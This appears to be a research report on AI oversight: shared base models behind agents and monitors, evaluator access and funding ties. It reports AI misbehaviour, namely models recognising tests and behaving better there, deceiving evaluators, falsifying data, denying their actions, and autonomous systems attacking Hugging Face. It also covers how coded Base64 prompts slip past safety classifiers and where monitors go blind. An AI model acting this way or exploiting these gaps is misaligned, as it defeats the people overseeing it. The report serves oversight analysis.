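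Reliance on a few base models matters for oversight when the monitor and the agent use the same model family. A business might buy an agent from one company and a monitoring service from another without realising that both run on GPT. An outage at OpenAI could then stop both, which is relatively harmless. A blind spot in GPT would be worse, because the agent would keep working while the monitor approved its mistakes.

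HubSpot's Breeze avoids part of this problem because it runs only on OpenAI's models but protects them with PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools from Meta. Staufer and colleagues found no documented safeguards against harmful actions for nine of the 30 agents, which may have less protection or just disclose less about it. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among model providers, which makes it easier to switch after an outage but does not add a second check.

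Staufer and colleagues chose agents that were popular or came from large companies, so the results may not hold for smaller ones. Like the inventory of classifiers, the Index counts products rather than how much each one is used.

### What the methods assume

Monitors that share no supplier can still all depend on models writing out their reasoning. Many current models do this before they act, and a monitor can read the reasoning for signs of bad intent. If models stopped reasoning in readable text, every monitor that relied on it would lose its main evidence.

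Researchers have been open about this dependency. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the paper together. They all saw promise in the same method, so their organisations' checks might have more in common than a list of names would show.

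In May 2026 the UK institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader study of such assumptions. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature to find out which properties of current models make oversight possible and how those properties could disappear. The table simplifies their findings for four methods.

| Method | What it needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
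| Reading a model's reasoning | Readable text that reflects what the model is doing | Reasoning in hidden internal states |
| Testing before release | Models that seldom recognise tests and change their behaviour | Better behaviour in tests than in ordinary use |
| Watching actions only | Harmful actions that look harmful | Harmful actions that look innocent |
| Reading internal activity | Internal concepts that people can interpret | Training that changes those concepts |

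UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, states that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. However, Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, and judged that newer methods were not yet ready to replace the current ones. The forecast is based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about important parts of it, including whether hidden reasoning will replace reasoning in text.

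The problem in the second row of the table affects almost everyone who tests a model. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the developer, METR and UK AISI could all reach the same wrong conclusion, even with separate staff, money and software. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during evaluation and act differently after release. More capable models may also be better at hiding that they have noticed a test. UK AISI reports that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

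Two of these assumptions are connected. Taylor notes in a summary of the report that a model's written reasoning also helps researchers detect when it is gaming a test. Losing readable reasoning would therefore weaken the monitors that read it and make test results harder to trust. Watching the model's actions would still provide some protection, so oversight does not depend entirely on readable reasoning.

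A developer's training choices can weaken this evidence for everyone who relies on it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August report, includes a section on models' reasoning being exposed to "grading pressure", meaning that the content of the reasoning could affect the score a model received in training. A model might then learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. An outside evaluator who later reads it would inherit that problem and might not know it.

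Safety classifiers rest on a simpler assumption, that harmful requests arrive in plain language. Wu and colleagues tested classifiers on a set of prompts that included some disguised with codes such as Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and numbers. They scored the classifiers with F1, which reaches 100% only if a classifier catches every unsafe item and raises no false alarms. The best classifier scored 91% across all prompts, but none exceeded 56% on the coded prompts or on the reasoning and answers that followed them. Even 56% may overstate their performance, because the two ShieldGemma models that came closest to it had identical scores throughout, as they would if both flagged everything. The weakness appeared in all five families of base models, so mixing families would not have reliably fixed it.

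Many classifiers also depend on a familiar format. They were trained on single prompts and answers, whereas an agent produces a long record of messages and actions. Pham and colleagues found that every public classifier they tested was badly calibrated on at least one unfamiliar format, with its stated confidence differing from its actual accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average. These errors matter because many systems use a classifier's confidence to decide whether to block something, let it through or ask a person.

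### The case for a common base

A common base model has advantages. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate their effort when only a few models need testing. More people may also look for faults in a widely used model. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that developers can update a separate safety classifier without changing the model it protects.

How quickly a repair spreads depends on how the base model reaches its users. When a company runs the model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with GPT, one update can fix every product that uses the current version, and a harmful update can spread just as quickly. When developers download a base model and train it further, they keep the old version until they repeat the training on a newer one. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3 in 2025, but its Octopus, from 2026, uses Qwen2.5, so a repair made only in Qwen3 would not have reached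 Octopus.

Further training can also make descendants of the same base model behave differently. Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B both come from Qwen3-8B, and both scored about 88% on prompts. On models' written reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard scored 84% and Qwen3Guard 76%. When the reasoning followed a coded prompt, YuFeng-XGuard scored 39% and Qwen3Guard 4%. YuFeng-XGuard had more than twice as much training data, but Wu and colleagues caution that data quality and other details of the training could also explain the difference.

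Even successive versions of one product can make opposite errors. Llama Guard 2 blocked a lot of safe material, while the larger version of Llama Guard 3 was more likely to let unsafe material through.

Pham and colleagues used a small amount of training to remove much of a weakness that UniGuard would otherwise have inherited from the Qwen3Guard model it was built on. On three tests with unfamiliar formats or rules, UniGuard gained an average of 45 points over that model. Its average F1 score on standard tests stayed within half a point of the original.

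Two classifiers with different scores can still miss many of the same items. Suppose one misses 10 of 100 unsafe items and another, built on the same base model, misses 20. If those 20 include all 10 that the first missed, adding the second classifier would catch nothing new. Wu and colleagues show that classifiers with a shared base can differ, but we can't tell from their results how many misses the classifiers have in common.

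A check that does not use a language model can provide a stronger kind of variety, because it has difficulty with different problems than a language model does. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A program that enforces physical limits can prevent a collision but cannot recognise that the handover is dangerous. A language model may recognise the danger but act too slowly to prevent a collision.

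### What developers would need to disclose

To measure shared dependencies from this inventory, researchers would need to know which monitors each developer uses and what share of its traffic each one covers. For each monitor, the developer would have to disclose the base model and version, the sources of the training data, and any model that wrote or labelled that data. It would also have to disclose which model the monitor checks and what happens when the monitor stops working. Researchers could then weight each family of base models by use and look for the smallest set of failures that could lead to each risk.

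Measuring shared blind spots would also require testing the monitors on the same known faults, each with the instructions and alarm thresholds that the developer gives it in practice. For monitors inside large developers, the developer would then have to release each verdict, not just average scores. Wu and colleagues' dataset and all 18 downloadable classifiers are public, so researchers could count those classifiers' joint misses now.

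Publishing everything could help attackers find the gaps. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose two levels of disclosure, according to Help Net Security. Developers would publish summary figures and give the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. This would protect sensitive details, but the public would depend on that auditor to notice and report common weaknesses.

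Developers could disclose their assumptions with less risk. Taylor recommends that they name the model properties each safety claim depends on and forecast whether those properties will last. Taylor also asks researchers to investigate which monitoring methods are likely to fail for the same reasons.

Companies have voluntarily disclosed little of this information so far. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

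## Which outside evaluators test which companies

Developers publish little about their monitors, but they often name the outside organisations that test their models, and those organisations also make announcements. These documents show which evaluators work with several developers at once and how much control each developer keeps over what its evaluators see and publish.

### A few names that recur

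OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) list the organisations that tested its o3 model before release: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. Four months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) named the same five and added SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose virology test was part of the outside evaluation of GPT-5. In November 2026 OpenAI chose METR and Apollo as embedded evaluators, along with Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

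Other developers use some of the same organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

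Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 assessments from August 2024 to July 2026. Apollo did twelve of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The February 2026 entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 records only that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and no later Anthropic model appears on the list.

An evaluator that works with several developers can compare their models. Apollo reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate Apollo had observed. But a weakness in a shared evaluator's method can distort its results for every developer it works with.

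The teams are small. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent challenges is to add more auditing organisations without losing quality. Until there are more, a long assignment at one developer may leave an evaluator with few people to send to another.

Evaluators also write standards together. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote proposals for auditing with Brundage and others, although this does not commit their employers to the proposals. Common standards make reports easier to compare, but if the standards leave out a risk, everyone who follows them could neglect it.

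### Coverage by risk

The table uses announcements by developers and evaluators from 2025 and 2026, along with the UK institute's July test of Mythos 5. A dash means these sources name no evaluator for that risk. Someone may still have tested for it, since system cards and confidential contracts may cover other work.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | SecureBio | SecureBio | – | – |
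| Cyberattacks | Irregular | UK AISI | – | – |
| Deception and loss of control | Apollo, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Accenture, METR | METR | Apollo, METR |
| Resistance to misuse | CAISI, UK AISI | Accenture | – | – |

Some of these entries involve judgement. SecureBio appears under biology at Anthropic because biology is its speciality. The two government institutes appear under misuse at OpenAI because OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits them with work on safeguards against biological misuse. It also credits them with testing capabilities, which may have included biology or cyberattacks. Apollo is missing from Anthropic's column because its most recent recorded involvement with the company is the assessment it declined to give. Several other entries, including those for Accenture and Transluce, are for work that is new or has not yet produced a report.

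The next table counts the evaluators in each row. Its last two columns give the smallest failure set at OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming that the evaluators depend on the developer for access and share no other component.

| Risk | Evaluators named | Most companies served by one evaluator | Smallest failure set, OpenAI | Smallest failure set, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 2 (SecureBio) | 1 | 1 |
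| Cyberattacks | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deception and loss of control | 5 | 4 (METR) | 4 | 2 |
| Resistance to misuse | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the developer is free to refuse access, all eight of these numbers fall to 1, as with the five invented evaluators.

Deception and loss of control have the most outside evaluators, but one of them, METR, is shared by more developers than any other evaluator. If METR's methods cannot detect some kind of misbehaviour, all four companies that use it lose part of their protection, and Google has no other named evaluator for these risks. In biology, SecureBio is the only named outside evaluator for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a flaw in its tests could affect both companies.

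The count of four evaluators testing for deception at OpenAI is also generous, because they have different tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of most of these tasks. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its output. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says resembles contract work. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

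Some of these tasks overlap. For example, Apollo and METR could both discover that training had rewarded deception. But only Transluce, of the four, has the specific task of checking whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests measure the right thing. If they don't, the smallest failure set for that fault may have one member, even with access guaranteed.

### The promises of September 2026

Amodei promised in an essay that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made the pledge after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

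Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for giving outside evaluators more access. It points out that they often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release, but the problem behind the attack arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before anyone outside tests it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's monitors and on how its staff respond to warnings, which evaluators cannot examine by testing the model alone.

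Anthropic invites evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help attackers, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to study this material in private and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

OpenAI set out its own approach on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the approach centres on safety claims and safety cases. Safety claims are specific assertions that evidence can test, and a safety case combines them into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI expects several evaluators to examine different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

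Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also favours testing developers' claims. A precise claim gives the evaluator something to disprove and makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a bad result as irrelevant. But because developers write the claims, a risk that OpenAI overlooks may be missing from its safety case. Evaluators who divide the claims among themselves could then all overlook it too. In its document, OpenAI partly addresses this by asking evaluators to identify risks the company has missed. Whether they can depends on how far they are allowed to go beyond the material OpenAI selects for them.

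### What the agreements allow

Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is in charge of testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to follow training and speak directly to staff. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

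METR's team followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace but kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that METR's access to tools and systems nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The two reports are compatible, since a company that cannot block a report may still be able to require redactions.

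OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo and Transluce have published the most about their terms, which the table compares with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
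| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Developer's control over the text | Can require redaction of certain sensitive findings | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |

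Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also screen the people Transluce sends, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

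The agreement has some unusual strengths. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, use some of their own tests, and study at least one model that OpenAI has not released. They will also report publicly what access they requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected their conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled its terms.

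METR has more freedom in its work at OpenAI, though only within a narrow area. It chooses its own priorities for the selected training run and can sample the model at different stages, read its training records and run experiments. It will look specifically for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

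Conversations with employees are more restricted. OpenAI has a list of approved employees Apollo's team can speak to freely. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find out what they are missing.

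Limiting evaluators to a list of approved contacts can do more harm than withholding a document. An evaluator who knows a document exists can ask for it and report a refusal. But an employee who has noticed an unexpected problem may be the only person who knows what the evaluator should ask about. If that employee has to come to management's attention before speaking to the evaluator, they may say nothing, and the evaluator would have no refusal to report.

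OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside evaluators, wrote that the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has a real security reason to set limits, since unreleased models and training methods are valuable to thieves and competitors. But this is a better reason to restrict copying or removing information than to restrict which employees may speak first.

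Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord, which asks for less than the pledge does.

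### From approval to redaction

The new publication terms are still better than earlier ones. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that tested models before release. Evaluators could use their work in academic publications only if they first submitted it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The contracts defined confidential information to include the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement.

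Read literally, that definition could require an evaluator to get permission before explaining the restrictions on its work. Readers of a favourable report would then have no way to learn what the evaluator could not examine. The contracts also treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In another excerpt, most confidentiality duties ended after two years, except those covering trade secrets, but by then a newer model would probably have replaced the one evaluated.

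OpenAI said it approved publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Both reasons are reasonable, because a report on how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, and an outside team can misunderstand an unfamiliar system. But a company can correct errors and remove secrets without the power to approve the whole report.

OpenAI also described how outside reviewers had changed its work. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could achieve. It asked outside evaluators to review the method, because few organisations outside the large developers could have run the experiments. OpenAI changed the final training process in response to their comments, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other recommendations. This is evidence that evaluators without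 full independence can still improve a test. It also shows a dependency, because reviewers who don't run an experiment themselves can detect errors in the original results only if the records reveal them.

The 2026 agreements replace approval of the whole text with requests for redaction, at least for Apollo and Transluce. Evaluators can also describe their limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as an essential condition of the work. Apollo can list questions it could not assess and explain how redactions weaken the evidence for its conclusions.

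The protection is weakest for information from employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and Apollo finds no log that proves it. Readers might learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring, but not that the monitor was off.

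The important gap for Transluce is internal-only models, because the pilot's terms do not let it publish a finding that an unreleased model deceives its developers. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the warning can bypass the company's managers. But the committee is the only named recipient outside management for findings Transluce cannot publish, so if it does not act, the warning could have no effect. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to the committee, but its announcement describes no appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

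### Is the developer the dependency that all its checks share?

Outside evaluators depend on the companies they test for access to unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI could end the work of all four embedded evaluators by withdrawing permission, and Anthropic could do the same to METR and Accenture.

An outright refusal is likely to become public. When Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute, for example, the omission made news. A narrower restriction is harder to notice, because the evaluation still takes place and produces a report. The right to disclose such limits is therefore important, because although it doesn't supply the missing evidence, it lets readers know that the evaluation was incomplete.

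The developer also supplies much of the evidence. Apollo, METR and Transluce will each study records that OpenAI made, including training data, monitoring records and transcripts. If four evaluators each independently missed 30% of the serious faults that leave a trace in a developer's records, all four would miss about 0.8% of those faults. If 5% of all serious faults left no trace and nobody could find them by other means, all four would miss about 5.8% of all serious faults. A fifth evaluator of the same quality would reduce that only to about 5.2%.

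An evaluator who tests the model directly, however, can find behaviour that the developer never recorded. METR and Apollo can both do this at OpenAI, and Transluce can use some of its own tools there. They therefore depend only partly on the company's records, though they still rely on OpenAI to give them the right model and enough computing power to test it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which offer a way to describe how much dependence remains. They placed the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level and judged the two highest not yet feasible. At the second level, auditors have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. By these definitions, the autumn agreements move towards the second level,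 but none lets evaluators prove that a developer has shown them everything important.

Outside evaluators do publish some findings that are unfavourable to developers. Apollo, for example, published a finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to finish tasks and denied its own actions. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, which, according to NPR, raised concerns about how close the company was to automating the development of successor models. METR also stated in its spring report on four companies that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from omissions it noted explicitly.

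These examples show that evaluators can publish uncomfortable results while keeping a developer's cooperation, but they don't show how often evaluators soften or omit results.

Researchers can test released models as ordinary customers, which requires much less permission from the company. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information. Such tests would continue even if every embedded evaluator had to leave. But they can start only after a model is released, and they cannot cover internal-only models, training records or the systems that monitor a company's own agents.

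The evaluators do not present embedded work as a complete solution. Apollo Research warned in September that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Transluce describes its pilot as a first step and says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. Transluce's staff were due to start at OpenAI in early December, so its report on what they requested and what OpenAI declined is still to come.

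## Money, staff and ownership ties among evaluators and developers

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its models may also depend on that developer, or on its shareholders, for money and staff. Some of these ties are public, but the records are scattered across grant databases, staff pages and investment announcements.

### A map of the Forum's members

On 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of ties among AI companies, their investors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can trace each connection to its source. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map, asked readers to report errors and warned that it was not exhaustive.

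The map shows that some billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund charities, some charities help set up evaluators, and staff move between all of these organisations. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. A few of the Forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, do not fit this pattern.

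Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. He signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, which lists him as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism.

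Not all such ties are dependencies. Hedley's past job at OpenAI does not make Guidelight rely on OpenAI to keep operating, whereas losing a main donor might stop Guidelight's work. A past job can leave someone loyal to a former employer or inclined to share its assumptions about which risks matter. It can also leave them distrustful of that employer, since some people quit AI companies over safety.

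Bak-Coleman looked for ties, so the map cannot show how many of the evaluators' staff have none. It also does not compare what connected and unconnected evaluators concluded about the same model, which researchers would have to do to show that ties soften evaluations.

Bak-Coleman's main conclusion needs less proof. He argues that independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence, and asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement involving BP and Shell. By that standard, the ties matter even if nobody acts on them, because the public may discount an accurate, favourable report. A scandal involving one donor could also damage the credibility of every evaluator that donor funds, including those that did careful work.

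### Where the money comes from

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides the broadest evidence on funding. It traced evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers themselves ran 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped, leaving about 166 run by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

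The funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. The cause may be innocent, because few funders may be willing to pay for such work. The analysis could include only what evaluators and funders disclosed.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $336 million since 2017, or 30–40% of tracked funding. These rough figures cover AI safety as a whole, so Coefficient's share of evaluators' funding could be higher or lower.

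A list of direct funders may also not show where the money originally came from. According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is unproven.

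If RAND, the intermediary, chose METR freely, Coefficient would have had little power to punish METR for an unwelcome report. But METR could still lose that source of money if Coefficient stopped funding the programme altogether.

Funding concentration can look lower than it is if investigators trace money only to the direct funders. Suppose an evaluator has four equal funders, and two of them pass on money from the same donor. The HHI is 0.25 for the direct funders but 0.375 for the original donors, and the largest share rises from 25% to 50%.

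The table shows some of the funding and ownership ties on record for four organisations.

| Organisation | Money on record | Link to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, including $10 million through RAND | Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic |
| Transluce | 38% of 2025 revenue from employees of two developers | Anthropic employees gave 32% and OpenAI employees 6% |
| Epoch AI | About 75% from Open Philanthropy, by an older statement | OpenAI commissioned its FrontierMath test |
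| Goodfire | A $50 million investment round in 2025 | Anthropic took part |

The Epoch AI figure comes from a comment on the funding site Manifund that quotes Epoch's own description of its finances, so it may be out of date. Epoch also works with large AI companies, including Google, and with government bodies such as Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Some of this money also depends on Anthropic's market value. If that value fell sharply, perhaps because an evaluator had found something alarming, Anthropic employees might donate less to several organisations at once. Transluce would be exposed because those employees provided almost a third of its revenue. Coefficient is less exposed because its main funders made most of their fortune from Facebook.

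Evaluators could become more dependent on Anthropic's value in future. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a sum that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at up to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients, but if 1% of that upper estimate went to AI safety, the field would receive $378 million, more than the article estimates Coefficient has given it since 2017.

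### Free access to models

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts access and free tokens from AI companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and developers charge customers by the token. Gyges argues that METR cannot be financially independent while it accepts tokens that may be worth millions of dollars.

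How far this is true depends on how METR uses the tokens. When it uses Anthropic's tokens to test an Anthropic model, they are like a product sample supplied for inspection and leave METR with no extra money to spend elsewhere. But METR also uses tokens for research and engineering, where they may save it money.

Suppose an evaluator receives $3 million worth of tokens from one developer and $10 million in donations from others. If it uses $2 million of the tokens to test that developer's models, the remaining $1 million subsidizes its other work. The developer then supplies about 9% of the resources for that other work. The evaluator could report this subsidy alongside its cash donations, so that readers could judge how much it depends on the developer without counting the tokens used to test the developer's models as payment.

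Free access could also create a shared blind spot if an evaluator uses a developer's model to write or grade its tests, though the same risk exists when the evaluator pays full price.

### What AEF-1 requires

According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets conditions for evaluators' independence and includes a checklist they can complete and publish. Transluce, itself an evaluator, therefore leads the body that sets these conditions.

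Section 2.2 requires that the company under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist includes specific questions about them. In a post on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that the rules and the questions leave large gaps.

The checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", but none about a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending job offer. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

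Three cases illustrate the gap. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's spring report on four companies, including OpenAI. The report's checklist did not include his recent job there. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. One member of METR's autumn team at Anthropic was discussing a job there, while the checklist's answer to the question about simultaneous employment was, correctly, "No".

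The general duty in section 2.4 partly addresses this criticism. A pending job offer is a potential conflict of interest, so an evaluator who hid one would breach the standard even though no question covers it. METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, and this suggests that METR understood the duty. But a general duty leaves evaluators to decide which ties are relevant, and Cunningham's recent job did not appear in the checklist. Asking about the past four years would be a simple improvement.

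Bak-Coleman is also right that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching section 2.2, which bars control by the company under test but does not mention its rivals. However, section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares that OpenAI held in it.

Goodfire is a real example of an evaluator with ties to two developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The example also depends on whether Anthropic still holds its stake.

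If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, any bias would probably be against OpenAI. The stake would give Goodfire some financial support from outside OpenAI, which could make it easier to publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI. But Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on its competitor, and OpenAI might hesitate to share confidential information with Goodfire. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology have a rule for similar conflicts that lets panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but bars them from voting on the affected recommendations.

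Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI company employees, so disclosure is possible. A small evaluator may not know what every donor owns, but it could reasonably ask its largest donors. Without that information, a reader might see only a charity's name and not know that the people behind it would lose money if the evaluated company did badly.

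The checklist's questions about personal ties also have gaps. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gave shares in an AI company to a sister still working there, takes money from a charity run by their father, and receives a job offer from the sister during the evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these conflicts.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for stronger conditions in its September letter, which would exclude evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs and those that do other significant commercial business with such companies. Whether Accenture qualifies would depend on how much other work it does with Anthropic. The Forum also asked for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It presented AEF-1 as an early example and said that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective.

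### When a developer buys into a testing company

A developer can also buy all or part of a company that tests AI systems. Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs evaluations, announced it would be the first independent model evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. It argued that outside testing would save governments from building their own expensive facilities.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale remained a separate company, but if it tested one of Meta's models, readers would have good reason to question whether it was independent in practice.

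Scale's other customers reacted quickly. Reuters reported that Google, the largest of them, planned to cut ties with Scale, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. These customers mainly bought training data, and these orders can reveal what a developer is working on. Their reaction suggests that even a minority stake can make rivals worry about confidentiality.

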